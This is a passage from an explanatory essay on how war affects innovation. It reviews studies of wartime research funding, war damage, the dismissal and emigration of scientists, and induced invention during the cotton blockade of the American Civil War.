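Like other difference-in-differences comparisons, this one cannot distinguish new invention from invention that moved between places. Gross and Sampat acknowledge this, and their results suggest that some invention did move. Clusters with little OSRD research patented less after the war, perhaps because inventive work moved to the heavily funded ones. Counties with OSRD patents in an electrical industry had roughly 90 per cent more workers in that industry by 1980, but Gross and Sampat also could not tell how many of those jobs would otherwise have been elsewhere.

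To find out whether the United States as a whole had changed, they compared it with Britain and France. For each country, they took the change in patenting in the fields that OSRD had funded most and subtracted the change in fields it had not funded. In the most heavily funded quarter of fields, patenting grew over 50 per cent more in the United States than in the other two countries. Among patents filed in the United States, the gap between American and foreign inventors was nearly 80 per cent.

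This is strong evidence that the war shifted American innovation towards electronics and communications. A worldwide rise in electronics cannot explain the shift, because it would have appeared in British and French patents too. War damage in those two countries may explain some of the gap if it hurt electronics more than other fields. But Britain's own large radar programme would make the American lead look smaller.

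Even so, the total could have stayed the same, because the calculation cancels out any overall change in American patenting. The results therefore do not show whether the United States invented more after 1945 than it would have without the war.

### What the research effort displaced

Scientists were scarcer than money. According to Gross and Sampat's working paper, OSRD's work already involved 78 per cent of the country's leading physicists and 52 per cent of its leading chemists by the autumn of 1941, before the United States had entered the war. Most of them had been doing other work. No list exists of the experiments they put off, and delayed work leaves few traces in patent records.

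OSRD's projects do not seem to have crowded out private invention nearby. Gross and Sampat found that in the early 1940s, patents without government funding grew about as fast in clusters with a lot of OSRD research as in clusters with less. But physicists came to MIT from all over the country, and a loss spread evenly across the other clusters would not show up in this comparison. The government also restricted civilian work directly, for example by stopping the production of television sets.

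The Patent Office also put secrecy orders on thousands of wartime applications, which stopped them from going forward and forbade inventors to disclose their ideas. Gross found in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023) that firms under these orders moved their patenting into other fields, and that secrecy held back commercial use of the inventions and later work that might have built on them. The orders were most common in fields such as radar and electronics, so those fields grew after the war despite them.

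Harley Kilgore, a senator from West Virginia, complained during the war that OSRD gave too much to big companies and elite universities and let them keep the patents. He thought this was unfair and slowed technical progress. Gross and Sampat can't test whether spreading contracts more widely would have produced better weapons, but they think he was right that the funding would widen the gap between regions.

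### Medicine

Medical research took only about 5 per cent of OSRD's budget, some $400 million in 2024 prices, and its wartime results were mixed. Researchers tested more than 14,000 compounds in search of new malaria drugs, but an existing drug remained the main one in use, and chloroquine, a much better drug, came too late for the war. The ratio of American military deaths from disease to deaths from injury fell from 1.02 in the First World War to 0.07 in the Second, and Gross and Sampat credit wartime research with much of this fall. They give it too much credit, because the influenza pandemic of 1918 inflated the earlier figure and doctors already had the first sulfa drugs before 1940.

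Gross and Sampat sorted 5.5 million scientific papers from 1930 to 1970 by subject, and compared subjects that the medical committee had funded with those it had not. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, a summary of their work, reports that the effect of the funding lasted for decades, eventually settling at about 60 per cent more papers in subjects that were new at the time of the war and just under 20 per cent more in established ones. Papers on penicillin rose from none before the war to 450 a year at the wartime peak, then fell to about 150 a year. Interest in malaria drugs faded after 1945.

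Basic research grew along with clinical research, even though the committee had paid for practical results. Quiggin's view that war favoured development at the expense of research seems to have been wrong for medicine over the longer run, because practical problems gave scientists new basic questions. The size of the effect is less certain. Subjects with no papers before 1940 have no earlier trend to compare with, and penicillin looked promising enough by 1941 that scientists would have studied it heavily without the committee, though probably later.

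### Artificial limbs

Wars can also redirect inventors through military purchasing, without any research agency. Clemens and Rogers (2023), in *Demand Shocks, Procurement Policies, and the Nature of Medical Innovation*, studied patents for artificial limbs during the American Civil War and the First World War. About 35,000 amputees survived the Civil War on the Union side alone, and about 300,000 survived the First World War worldwide. In both periods, American patents for artificial limbs rose to about two and a half times the level expected from trends in other medical and mechanical patents. British patents for artificial limbs rose in the First World War but not in the American Civil War. In Spain, which fought in neither war, they did not rise in either period.

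How governments paid also affected what people invented. During the Civil War the Union paid a fixed $75 for an artificial leg and $50 for an arm, although one leading manufacturer said a leg cost him $150 to make. Soldiers chose their limbs from an approved list. Clemens and Rogers read about 1,200 patents, then trained a computer model to classify some 750,000 others by what the inventor tried to improve. The share of limb patents aimed at cheaper or simpler production doubled in the Civil War, and more of them mentioned comfort.

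In the First World War, medical officials had more say than soldiers in the choice of artificial limbs, and they wanted the soldiers back at work. Inventors paid less attention to comfort and more to attachments for jobs such as welding and woodworking. This change fits the difference in buyers well, but the details are uncertain because the evidence covers only two wars and 814 American limb patents in a century. Some of the inventors may also have left other useful work.

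### Could another country copy OSRD?

Politicians often call for a new Manhattan Project to deal with some other problem. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (2020), Gross and Sampat argue that a better example is the broader wartime agency that started the bomb project and ran dozens of others. They think several of its methods are still useful, especially in a crisis, but warn against assuming the methods would work as well in other settings.

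Some of the reasons are clear from the history. OSRD worked with military customers who knew what they needed and would use the results immediately. It began when the government funded almost no outside research, so a few billion dollars could change a great deal. Gross and Sampat note that today's research system is larger and more global, and that knowledge may now move more easily between places, which could make a lasting local effect harder to repeat. Many later attempts to create regional technology hubs have disappointed.

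Even the American government kept only part of the wartime model for medicine. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) took over the medical committee's remaining contracts in 1945 and adapted the committee's system of expert review, but mostly let scientists choose their own subjects. Van Slyke, an early NIH official, said in 1962 that wartime needs had justified telling researchers what to work on.

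## What happens to technology in the countries where a war is fought?

Almost no fighting reached the United States during the Second World War, so its factories and laboratories could keep working. *The Price of War* (Federle, Meier and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 60 economies between 1870 and 2023 to study what happens to countries with fighting on their own soil, which it calls war sites. Countries that take part in a war fought elsewhere are belligerents, and all others are third countries.

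### Telling war sites from other belligerents

The standard database of wars lists which countries took part in each war between states, but not where they fought. So Federle and colleagues used military histories to locate 1,737 battles and assigned the casualties to countries by present-day borders. In the Gulf War of 1990–91, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Israel count as war sites and the United States as a belligerent. Naval battles and fighting on remote islands don't count, so Pearl Harbor does not make the United States a war site.

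They then followed each economy for eight years after a war began and compared it with its own pre-war trend. Because bloodier wars do more damage, they scaled their estimates by casualties (the dead, wounded, missing and captured) as a share of the war site's population. Their main results are for a war with a casualty share of 2 per cent, which is about average.

In a country where a war is fought, output falls to almost 10 per cent below its trend about four years after the war starts. It is still about 5 per cent below after eight years and takes about twelve to recover, although half of all wars last two years or less. The capital stock shrinks by more than 4 per cent, partly because firms stop investing. Total factor productivity (TFP) drops immediately and sharply. It stays flat in third countries and rises slightly in belligerents fighting abroad, but that rise is not statistically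 significant, so it is poor evidence that fighting abroad improves technology.

War sites and belligerents both raised military spending by up to 2.5 per cent of GDP and recruited nearly 1 per cent of their population into the armed forces. If this mobilisation alone explained the war sites' losses, belligerents should have suffered similar ones.

At war sites, as in a slump, TFP falls when factories stand idle, in this case because they have no coal or their workers cannot reach them. The fall doesn't mean that people there forgot how to make things. Output later returns to its trend, which fits this reading, since a country that still has its knowledge can use it again once fuel and transport are restored. But Federle and colleagues found no sign that war sites end up on a higher trend than before.

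### Did the wars cause the losses?

A country may go to war because its economy is already failing, in which case some of its losses would have happened without the war. Federle and colleagues found signs of this for civil and colonial wars, which tend to follow slowing growth and rising inflation, but no such signs for wars between states.

They then read historical accounts of why each war between states began, and dropped six in which short-term economic trouble seems to have mattered. One was the Falklands War of 1982, which Argentina's military government started after failing to reform the economy. In the remaining wars, past growth and inflation did not help predict which countries would become war sites, and the estimated losses were almost the same as before.

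This is good evidence that war caused the fall in output. The main remaining doubt, which Federle and colleagues acknowledge, is that an aggressor may attack a neighbour because it expects that neighbour to grow stronger. In that case, the neighbour would have grown faster than its past trend in peacetime, and the estimates understate its losses. The causal case is weaker for TFP, because the tests dealt with growth and inflation, and because TFP data exist for only 40 outbreaks of war at a war site, compared with 206 for output.

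### Weak investment after recent wars

Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *The Economic Consequences of War*, studied 115 conflicts and 145 countries since the Second World War. They found that GDP fell by 13 per cent on average and had not recovered after a decade. Investment collapsed as credit became scarce, and governments financed their spending through inflation, which made imported machinery more expensive. That matters for technology because many countries get new methods mainly by buying foreign machines.

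Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Macroeconomics of War and Recovery*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, that output in their sample fell by 3 per cent at the start of a conflict, 7 per cent after five years and 11 per cent after ten. This is about half the loss that Benmelech and Monteiro found over a similar period, but still more than the typical loss from a banking crisis. Balima and colleagues used a form of difference-in-differences that compares a country entering a conflict only with countries that had none around the same time. They think the earlier study may have overstated the losses by comparing countries in conflict with peaceful ones that differed in other ways.

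Their own estimate may also be too high. They asked ChatGPT whether each conflict had a large effect on the economy, checked the answers by hand, and left out conflicts that seemed too small to matter. Choosing wars partly by the damage they did makes war look more damaging, and the estimated loss was somewhat smaller when they included every conflict.

All three studies find that war sites lose output for years, but they differ on whether output recovers. The mix of countries may explain part of the disagreement. The 60 economies in Federle and colleagues' study produce about nine-tenths of the world's output, while the other two studies include many more small and poor countries. Federle and colleagues got similar results when they left out both world wars, so the recoveries after 1945 do not explain the disagreement.

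Balima and colleagues also examined what happened after 158 conflicts ended. If peace lasted at least five years, output rose by about 3.8 per cent over that time, recovering roughly half of the wartime loss. If fighting resumed, output did not recover at all.

Balima and colleagues found that capital and TFP grew no faster in countries recovering from war than in countries that had been at peace. Most of the recovery came from people going back to work, probably including discharged soldiers and returning refugees. Textbook growth theory instead predicts that firms will rush to invest, because after a war destroys machines, each new machine should add more to output than it would have before.

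They found the same pattern in the accounts of some five million firms. After nearby fighting ended, surviving firms hired a few more people, but their capital stayed low and their productivity barely improved. Firms short of money had the most trouble replacing what they had lost, while exporters and firms with sound finances did better. This suggests a lack of credit was part of the problem.

### Did bombing help Germany and Japan?

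West Germany and Japan are the usual counter-examples. Both lost the Second World War with many of their cities in ruins, then grew faster than most of the victors. One popular explanation is that bombing destroyed old machines, so firms had to replace them with new ones.

West German industry kept most of its capital despite the war and the Allied removals that followed. The economic historian Tamás Vonyó collects the estimates in *The Audit of Defeat*, a chapter of his book on the country's post-war growth. Bombing and ground fighting destroyed 17.4 per cent of industrial capital, but seriously damaged only 6.5 per cent of machinery and equipment. The Allies removed assets worth roughly another 4 per cent, and firms that expected to lose their plants neglected repairs and investment, which reduced the capital stock by almost 3 per cent more.

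These losses were small compared with what Germany had built before and during the war. Industrial capital grew by 75 per cent between 1936 and 1943, and the number of machine tools rose from about 1.3 million in 1938 to 2.1 million in 1943. In 1948, West German industry still had considerably more capital than before the war. Its equipment was also newer, because of the armaments boom rather than the bombing.

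The German car industry provides a small test of the idea that losing old machines is an advantage. Opel, which had dominated the market until 1939, suffered more damage than Ford or Volkswagen, lost its factories in the Soviet zone, and had part of its main plant dismantled. It could not regain its lead. Ford's Cologne works and Volkswagen kept nearly all their equipment, most of it recently installed, and won much larger market shares than they had held before the war. The comparison is only suggestive, because the British occupiers also treated Ford and Volkswagen more favourably.

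East Germany's experience supports the same conclusion. By 1948 its industrial capital had fallen to about four-fifths of the pre-war level, largely because the Soviet Union had shipped factories away as reparations. It had far more reason than West Germany to start again with new machines, yet it fell behind. However, central planning could explain much of this gap.

Japan's cities suffered much more. American bombers targeted 66 of them and destroyed about half of the built-up area in the typical one. Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the population of 303 cities, most of them barely touched, to find out how long the damage lasted. They estimated how much of each city's change in population between 1940 and 1947 came from bombing, using the number of deaths and destroyed buildings per head. They then related this to the city's later growth:

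growth after 1947 = b × growth from 1940 to 1947 due to bombing + other factors

A b of 0 means a bombed city never makes up its loss, and a b of −1 means it makes up exactly what it lost. If bombing had helped cities by clearing the ground, they would have grown past where they would otherwise have been, and b would be well below −1. After allowing for growth before the war, Davis and Weinstein estimated b at −0.76 by 1960 and −1.03 by 1965. The typical bombed city was therefore back on its old path within twenty years and no further ahead, although the margin of error leaves room for a modest gain or loss.

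The populations of the most heavily damaged cities grew by 55 to 96 per cent between 1947 and 1960, and government reconstruction spending explained less than one percentage point of that growth.

Population is a poor measure of technology, so a second paper by Davis and Weinstein, *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2008), looked at eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities. It found that a bombed city typically recovered its share of the country's manufacturing as well. Takeda and Yamagishi (2024), in *The economic dynamics of city structure*, found that Hiroshima regained its old layout in only five years, which they explain by the advantages that people and firms get from being close together.

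Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* notes that other studies of bombing have reached mixed conclusions. Comparing cities cannot detect a benefit that reached all of Japan equally, such as a national change in policy after the defeat. But a benefit from clearing old buildings and machines should have been largest where the bombs fell, and Davis and Weinstein did not find one there.

### Why the fast growth was mostly catching up

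According to Vonyó (2014), in *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder* ("economic miracle"), West German industrial output grew between 1938 and 1955 entirely because firms used more labour and capital, with no contribution from total factor productivity (TFP). Methods elsewhere had kept improving, so West Germany had a backlog of better techniques to adopt. Vonyó thinks this backlog kept German growth high until the post-war boom ended in the early 1970s.

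Such growth can be misleading. Suppose the technological frontier advances by 2 per cent a year, while a country at war makes no progress for seventeen years. It ends up nearly 30 per cent below where it would have been. If its productivity then grows at 4 per cent a year, it needs about another seventeen years to return to its old path. Someone who looked only at the second period would see a growth miracle, although the country gained nothing from the war and was poorer for over thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

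Much of West Germany's early recovery did not need new techniques. Its territory had fewer than 40 million people in 1939 and almost 48 million by the end of 1950, because millions of ethnic Germans had fled or been driven out of eastern Europe. Many ended up in villages with little work while city factories were short of labour. In *The bombing of Germany* (2012), Vonyó showed that the lack of urban housing kept workers away and left industrial capacity idle until builders had replaced the bombed homes. Bombing therefore delayed the recovery, but once workers could live near the factories again, output per machine rose without new inventions.

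This helps explain why West Germany did much better than the countries in Balima and colleagues' sample. Its industry already had most of the machines it needed, new workers had arrived, and the peace lasted.

Foreign knowledge also helped, though it is harder to say how much. Under the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for western Europe, the US government paid for managers from Italy and other countries to visit American factories. This was sensible, since Bianchi and Giorcelli found that wartime management training raised American firms' sales for at least ten years. But Vonyó traces West Germany's revival to the industrial base and labour force it had after the war, rather than to the Marshall Plan or market reforms. Imported methods probably mattered more for closing the productivity gap later than for starting the recovery.

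Allied teams also took knowledge out of Germany. They collected patents and technical papers from German firms and brought some scientists home with them, which spread existing techniques to the victors. In principle, German firms could keep using a process after the Allies copied the documents, but they lost the expertise of the scientists who moved abroad.

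## How much does a country lose when its scientists are killed, expelled or cut off?

German industry still had most of its machines after the Second World War, but German universities had lost many of their best scientists before the war began. On 7 April 1933, the Nazi government passed a law to remove Jews and political opponents from the civil service, which included most university professors. One Jewish grandparent was enough for dismissal, even for a baptised Christian. Until 1935, the law exempted people who had held their posts since 1914, had fought at the front in the First World War, or had lost a father or son in it.

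*Quality Matters* (Waldinger, 2010) cites a 1937 count of 1,111 dismissals in 1933 and 1934, about 15 per cent of the researchers at German universities. Mathematics lost 18 per cent of its researchers, including John von Neumann and Richard Courant. After annexing Austria in 1938, the Nazi government extended the dismissals to universities there. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) counts 93 dismissed chemists in the two countries, or 17 per cent of the total.

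Economists have studied these dismissals closely because the government chose people by ancestry and politics, not by how well their research was going. Some mathematics departments, such as Göttingen's, lost more than half their staff. Others had employed no Jews or known opponents of the regime, so they lost nobody and can serve as a comparison group.

### Students suffered more than colleagues

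Waldinger first studied doctoral students. Students at good departments usually have better careers, but good departments also attract better students, so comparing careers alone can't show how much the teaching matters. The dismissals suddenly changed the quality of some departments for reasons unrelated to their students.

Waldinger scored each mathematician by counting the citations to the articles they had published in leading journals between 1925 and 1932, then dividing by eight, the number of years. Someone with two articles, cited ten times and six times, scored 2. The quality of a department was the average score of its members. A department whose three mathematicians scored 1, 2 and 3 had a quality of 2, which fell to 1.5 if the best of them had to leave. Waldinger then followed everyone who took a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, and used the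 dismissals to estimate how changes in department quality affected their careers.

Department quality had large effects on students' careers. An increase in quality of one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differ from the average, made students 13 percentage points more likely to publish their dissertation in a top journal and 10 points more likely ever to become a full professor. It also raised their lifetime citations by 6.3, when the average student received about 11.

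Universities were also slow to replace the people they had dismissed. The law had officially retired the senior professors, and the German states did not want to pay both a pension and a successor's salary. A university could therefore fill the post only if the dismissed professor gave up the pension. Most dismissed mathematicians soon emigrated, which made it very hard for them to keep supervising their old students informally. As a result, Germany lost part of the next generation of mathematicians as well as the professors. The effect could be larger or smaller in laboratory sciences, where students depend more on equipment.

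In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger found no evidence that the physicists, chemists and mathematicians who kept their posts became less productive when they lost colleagues in their own department, even very good ones. In an earlier draft (2009), Waldinger did find that losing a co-author of average quality, who might work at another university, reduced a scientist's output by about 13 per cent in physics and 16.5 per cent in chemistry. That result deserves less weight because the published abstract doesn't repeat it.

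Waldinger's finding seems to conflict with the agglomeration that Gross and Sampat found around Boston. But Waldinger followed the remaining scientists only until 1938, whereas Boston's growth took decades and came largely from newcomers. Good scientists may do little for the productivity of their current colleagues and still help to attract others later.

### Lost scientists and bombed buildings

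German departments that lost scientists to dismissals struggled to attract equally good replacements. Moser and colleagues cite later work by Waldinger, which found that these departments suffered large and lasting falls in output, mainly because the scientists they hired afterwards were not as good.

German universities then suffered a second shock when Allied bombs destroyed many of their buildings. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used both shocks to compare the loss of people with the loss of buildings:

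| Loss to a department | Fall in output soon afterwards | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of its scientists | 0.2 standard deviations | The loss persisted |
| 10 per cent of its buildings and facilities | 0.05 standard deviations | The loss did not persist |

In the short run, losing a given share of scientists did about four times as much damage as losing the same share of buildings. The gap grew over time because the universities recovered from the bombing but not from the dismissals. Bombed Japanese cities recovered from their damage in much the same way.

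Losing 10 per cent of a department's scientists at random would probably have done less harm, because the dismissed scientists were unusually good. Most dismissals happened in departments of above-average quality, and in many of these the people who left had been more productive than those who stayed. The comparison also uses shares rather than costs, so it can't show whether a government with a fixed budget should spend it on salaries or laboratories.

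Equipment matters too. A study described in *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, 2021) used explosions, fires and floods at research institutions to measure the effect of losing it. Scientists who lost specialised equipment had a substantial and lasting fall in output. Builders can put up a new lecture hall in a year or two, but an instrument that a team has built and adjusted for its own experiments may be nearly as hard to replace as a person.

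### What the United States gained

By 1944 more than 133,000 German Jewish refugees had reached the United States, including about 2,400 academics. Refugee physicists such as Leo Szilard, Hans Bethe and Edward Teller joined the core of the Manhattan Project. The physicists' contribution is hard to measure because much of their work was secret and few patented it. Moser and colleagues therefore studied chemists, who patent more of what they discover.

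Moser and colleagues began with 166 classes of technology in which academic chemists from Germany or Austria had taken out American patents between 1920 and 1970. Refugees to the United States had patented in 60 of these classes, while only other German chemists had patented in the remaining 106. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose 31 per cent more in the refugees' classes than in the others. The published version (2014) reports the same figure.

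The refugees might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. Their fields were on average about four years younger than the others, and young fields often grow quickly. To deal with this, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which the dismissed chemists had patented before 1933, when they had no reason to think about prospects in America. This method gave a much larger increase of 71 per cent.

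Moser and colleagues explain the difference partly by the obstacles refugees faced. Britain often had first pick of the most prominent scientists, and antisemitism kept refugees out of some of the best American jobs. The chemical company Du Pont rejected Carl Neuberg, whom some called the father of modern biochemistry, because he "looked" too Jewish. If refugees ended up in less promising fields, a simple comparison would understate their influence. But the estimates fell when Moser and colleagues allowed for the trend in each field before 1933, so 71 per cent is probably too high. It is safer to conclude that the gain was sizeable than to rely on either number.

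Only 26 of the dismissed chemists worked in the United States, and 13 of them held all of the group's 157 American patents, so they did not produce the whole increase themselves. They also did not make established American inventors more productive. Moser and colleagues followed 210,410 Americans who had patented in these classes before 1933. Those who worked mainly in the refugees' fields were no more productive afterwards than the rest, and in some estimates slightly less so.

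The increase came from people who were new to the fields. Before 1933, about 116 Americans a year took out their first patent in the average patent class with refugees, compared with 175 in the average class without them. Afterwards, the figure rose to 179 in classes with refugees and fell to 163 in the others. Some of these newcomers had worked directly with the refugees. Arnold Weissberger, for example, failed to get a university post in Britain, joined Kodak in Rochester and shared a patent there with an American, Henry Porter. The refugees' co-inventors became active in these fields mainly after 1940 and kept patenting through the 1950s. People who had worked with those co-inventors also patented more, and for even longer.

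This fits what Waldinger found in Germany. Leading scientists seem to have the most influence on people they train or work with directly, and much less on established researchers nearby.

It's less clear how much of the American gain was an increase in total invention. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, and Moser and colleagues take this as a sign that total invention rose, but their own averages leave some doubt. The number of completely new inventors rose from 92 to 112 a year in the average refugee class, but fell from 144 to 109 in the average class without refugees. Nearly two-thirds of the difference between these changes therefore comes from the fall in the other fields. The Depression or the war may have reduced entry everywhere, but less in the refugees' fields. Or young chemists may have entered the refugees' fields instead of others, in which case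 part of the gain was only a change in the direction of innovation.

### When newcomers compete for the same posts

The arrival of Soviet mathematicians in the 1990s had a very different effect. More than 1,000 mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, about 30 per cent of them to the United States, according to an NBER summary (2012). In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians who worked on the same subjects as the Soviets with those who did not.

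The American mathematicians whose work overlapped most with that of the Soviets became less productive. They were more likely to move to a lower-ranked institution or stop publishing, and less likely to write an exceptionally influential paper. The total output of the existing American mathematicians fell, and the Soviet arrivals made up the difference. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrivals greatly increased the total amount of mathematics produced.

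The most likely reason is that academic mathematics has a limited number of jobs and journal pages, at least for some years. A department with one opening that hires a Soviet mathematician can't also hire an American. Chemists working for companies are less constrained, because a profitable invention can pay for more research and the patent office doesn't limit how many patents it grants. But universities also had few jobs in the 1930s, so the number of academic posts can't be the whole explanation.

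Moser and colleagues followed American chemistry until 1970, long enough for the refugees' students to have careers of their own, whereas Borjas and Doran published their results only about twenty years after the Soviet mathematicians arrived. A count of articles in leading journals also can't rise much if the journals don't print more pages, so Borjas and Doran's finding about total output may partly reflect how they measured it. That would not explain why Americans moved to weaker universities or left research.

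Neither study found that newcomers made established Americans in their fields more productive, so the two agree more than their headlines suggest. Newcomers add most when they bring knowledge that younger people can learn and employers have money to hire both groups, and least when they do the same work as people already there and jobs are scarce.

### Drafted and killed

The American draft in the First World War allows a similar comparison for inventors who left their companies. Yoon, in *Inventors and Firm Innovation*, matched patent records with draft registrations, military records and the 1920 census. Most of the men drafted had registered in the early rounds, which covered ages 21 to 30, so a company that worked mainly with inventors in their twenties was likely to lose more of them than one that worked with men of fifty.

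When a company lost 10 per cent of the inventors on its own teams, its patent applications fell by about 12 per cent a year. Losing other inventors in the same county had no clear effect. When its industry lost 10 per cent of its other inventors, the company's applications rose by 8 per cent. The increase came from companies that were already highly inventive, while less inventive ones patented less, perhaps because they had relied on other people's ideas. New inventors and companies also entered the industries that had lost people, so patenting in those industries did not fall overall.

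These results nearly mirror Borjas and Doran's. Losing a teammate hurts a company, but losing a rival can help it. However, Yoon traced inventors through a postwar census, so the study mostly covers men who came home. The draft took them away for a year or two, and they brought their skills back.

Wartime deaths did lasting damage to innovation. Repetto, Cipullo and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Capital Shocks and Innovation*, linked the number of soldiers each British parish lost in the First World War to patents from 1895 to 1979. They found that 10 per cent more deaths reduced the chance that a parish produced any patent by 0.09 to 0.12 percentage points, or about one parish in a thousand. This effect is small, but so is a 10 per cent difference in deaths, such as losing 22 men instead of 20.

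The effect on breakthrough patents was about three times as large. Every breakthrough is also a patent, so this implies that some parishes kept patenting but no longer produced important inventions. Repetto and colleagues also found that deaths reduced both the number of new inventors and the output of established ones, especially in complex fields and those close to the technological frontier. Losses were smaller where people moved more, collaborated more or had stronger local networks of inventors, but these advantages offset only part of the damage.

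In Yoon's study, new inventors replaced the missing ones, but in Britain they did not. One reason may be that the British dead included many young men who would have become inventors later but appear in no patent record. Another possible reason is that an industry can recruit from the whole country, while a village relies mostly on its own people. Comparing parishes would overstate the national loss if inventors moved from parishes with many deaths to those with few, and understate it if the deaths harmed every parish alike.

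### Scientists who stay but cannot work normally

A country can also lose research while its scientists are alive and at home. Before 1914, scientists in Britain, France and Germany read each other's journals and attended the same conferences. The war cut these links, and afterwards Allied scientists boycotted scientists from Germany and its former allies for several years. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from abroad with those in fields that had relied more on research from home.

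Scientists who had depended on foreign work published less in leading journals after 1914 and introduced fewer new ideas that inventors later used. Yoon summarises the result as a decrease in both new knowledge and new technology. The effect was strongest for scientists who had relied on the very best foreign papers, which suggests that access to a few leading discoveries mattered more than access to foreign research in general. Other wartime burdens, such as conscription and shortages, could explain the result only if they affected the fields that had depended on foreign work more than other fields.

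After the Soviet Union collapsed, most of its scientists did not emigrate, but the state could no longer pay them properly, and many left research. In *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), Ina Ganguli studied small emergency grants that the financier George Soros funded for thousands of these scientists. Scientists qualified if they had published enough articles, so Ganguli could compare those just above the cut-off with those just below it, who were otherwise much alike. For scientists near the cut-off, the grants substantially increased the number of articles they published and made them more likely to stay in science.

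This suggests that a fairly small amount of money can prevent a much larger loss if it arrives early. The grant probably worked so well because the scientists were already trained and their salaries had collapsed. It would do less for a well-paid researcher, and nothing for one who had already been killed or had settled abroad.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 combined most of these losses. In *The effects of war on Ukrainian research*, De Rassenfosse, Murovana and Uhlbach (2023) surveyed Ukrainian scientists in late 2022 and estimated that nearly a fifth had already left the country. The most active researchers were more likely to go. Some of those who stayed had left research, and others could not reach their laboratories or had little time for their work. These early figures rely on scientists' own accounts. They measure how many scientists left and how much working time the others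 lost, but not how many discoveries will eventually be lost. Some of those who left may also return.

### National loss and world loss

When a scientist flees, the home country can lose much more than the world does. Suppose a German chemist who would have made ten inventions at home has to flee, loses two years finding work and makes eight abroad. Germany loses ten inventions and the world loses two. If the chemist takes a job from an American who would have made three inventions and now makes none, the world loses five. If the chemist instead trains an American who makes four inventions and would otherwise have made none, the world gains two.

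When Germany dismissed well-known academics in the 1930s, the world probably lost much less than Germany did. About nine in ten of the dismissed chemists found professional work abroad, including 26 each in Britain and the United States. The increase in American patenting that Moser and colleagues found may even have exceeded what these chemists would have invented in Germany, if enough of the Americans they attracted to their fields would not otherwise have become inventors.

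The Soviet case is harder to judge. Borjas and Doran's results imply that the Soviet mathematicians who emigrated added little to the total output of American mathematics. Whether the world lost by their leaving therefore depends on what they would have done at home. Soviet science was short of money, so they might have done very little there, and leaving may have saved careers that would otherwise have ended.

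The refugees in these studies were also the ones who managed to escape and find work. Less famous and older scholars found it harder to get suitable posts. American consulates demanded financial guarantees from refugees, and after war broke out barely 10 per cent of the Jews on the waiting lists could meet the requirements. Few of the dismissed mathematicians stayed in Germany, and most of those who did died in concentration camps or killed themselves. Every country lost the discoveries these people would have made and the work of the students they would have taught.

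Isolation can also hurt every country involved. A refugee chemist who leaves Germany for the United States takes knowledge there, but when German and British scientists stop reading each other's work, neither country gains a scientist. Both have to rediscover what the other side already knows or do without it.

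## Do shortages and blockades force useful invention?

When the First World War cut scientists off from foreign research, they published less. But a shortage of foreign cotton or rubber may encourage invention, because it gives people a reason to look for a substitute. Sombart's account of timber and coke relied on this idea, which economists now call induced innovation.

### Why scarcity should change what people invent

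The economist John Hicks described induced innovation in 1932, and Daron Acemoglu turned it into a formal model in 2002. When an input becomes scarce its price rises, so an inventor can earn more from a method that uses less of it or makes better use of a substitute. Hanlon (2014), in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention*, applies Acemoglu's model to a textile industry that can spin two kinds of cotton. Each machine suits only one kind, and its designer holds a patent worth:

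value of the design = constant × (price of the cloth)^(1/α) × quantity of that cotton ÷ interest rate

Here α is cotton's share of the value of the cloth. Suppose a blockade cuts off the first kind of cotton and mills buy much more of the second. Machines for the second kind now have a bigger market, which makes designing them more profitable. But the extra cloth made from that cotton also sells for less, which makes designing the machines less profitable.

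Which effect is stronger depends on the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio in which buyers use two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 per cent. Inventors focus on the input that has become more plentiful if the elasticity is above 1, and on the scarce one if it is below 1. If it is above 2, the new machines raise demand for the plentiful input so much that it ends up more expensive, relative to the scarce one, than before the shortage.

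All these predictions compare one technology with another, so they concern only the direction of innovation. Total invention could rise if the shortage draws in new people or money, or fall if it ruins the firms that pay for research.

### British machines for Indian cotton

In 1860 Britain got 77 per cent of its raw cotton from the United States and 17 per cent from India. The American Civil War began in April 1861, and the Union navy blockaded the southern ports. British textile output fell by as much as half, and hundreds of thousands of mill workers lost their jobs or worked short hours.

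India was the only other large supplier, but its cotton was hard to use. The seeds were small and clung to the fibres, and American gins (machines that remove seeds) cut up the fibres. Traders also added dirt and salt water to increase the weight. The main problem was cleaning the cotton without damaging it, which was the job of gins, openers, scutchers and some carding machines.

Hanlon collected British patents from 1855 to 1876 and compared these three types of machine with 19 other technologies for preparing and spinning fibres. The three types made up about 4 to 6 per cent of the patents before the war, more than 15 per cent during it and 6 per cent again by 1867. By his difference-in-differences estimate, their patents roughly tripled relative to the others. Patents valuable enough for their owners to pay a renewal fee after three years also increased sharply, though that estimate is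 less precise.

Some of these ideas quickly reached the factory floor. Dobson & Barlow, a large machine maker, had sold no gins just before the war but went through four designs in about four years. Hanlon estimated how much Indian cotton the mills wasted by assuming that the rise in total waste between 1860 and 1862 came entirely from the switch to Indian cotton. On that basis, mills lost about 22 per cent of Indian cotton's weight in 1862 and 15.5 to 17.9 per cent by 1866–68. Workers' growing experience with the material may explain some of the improvement. Even then, the loss was well above the roughly 10 per cent for other cotton.

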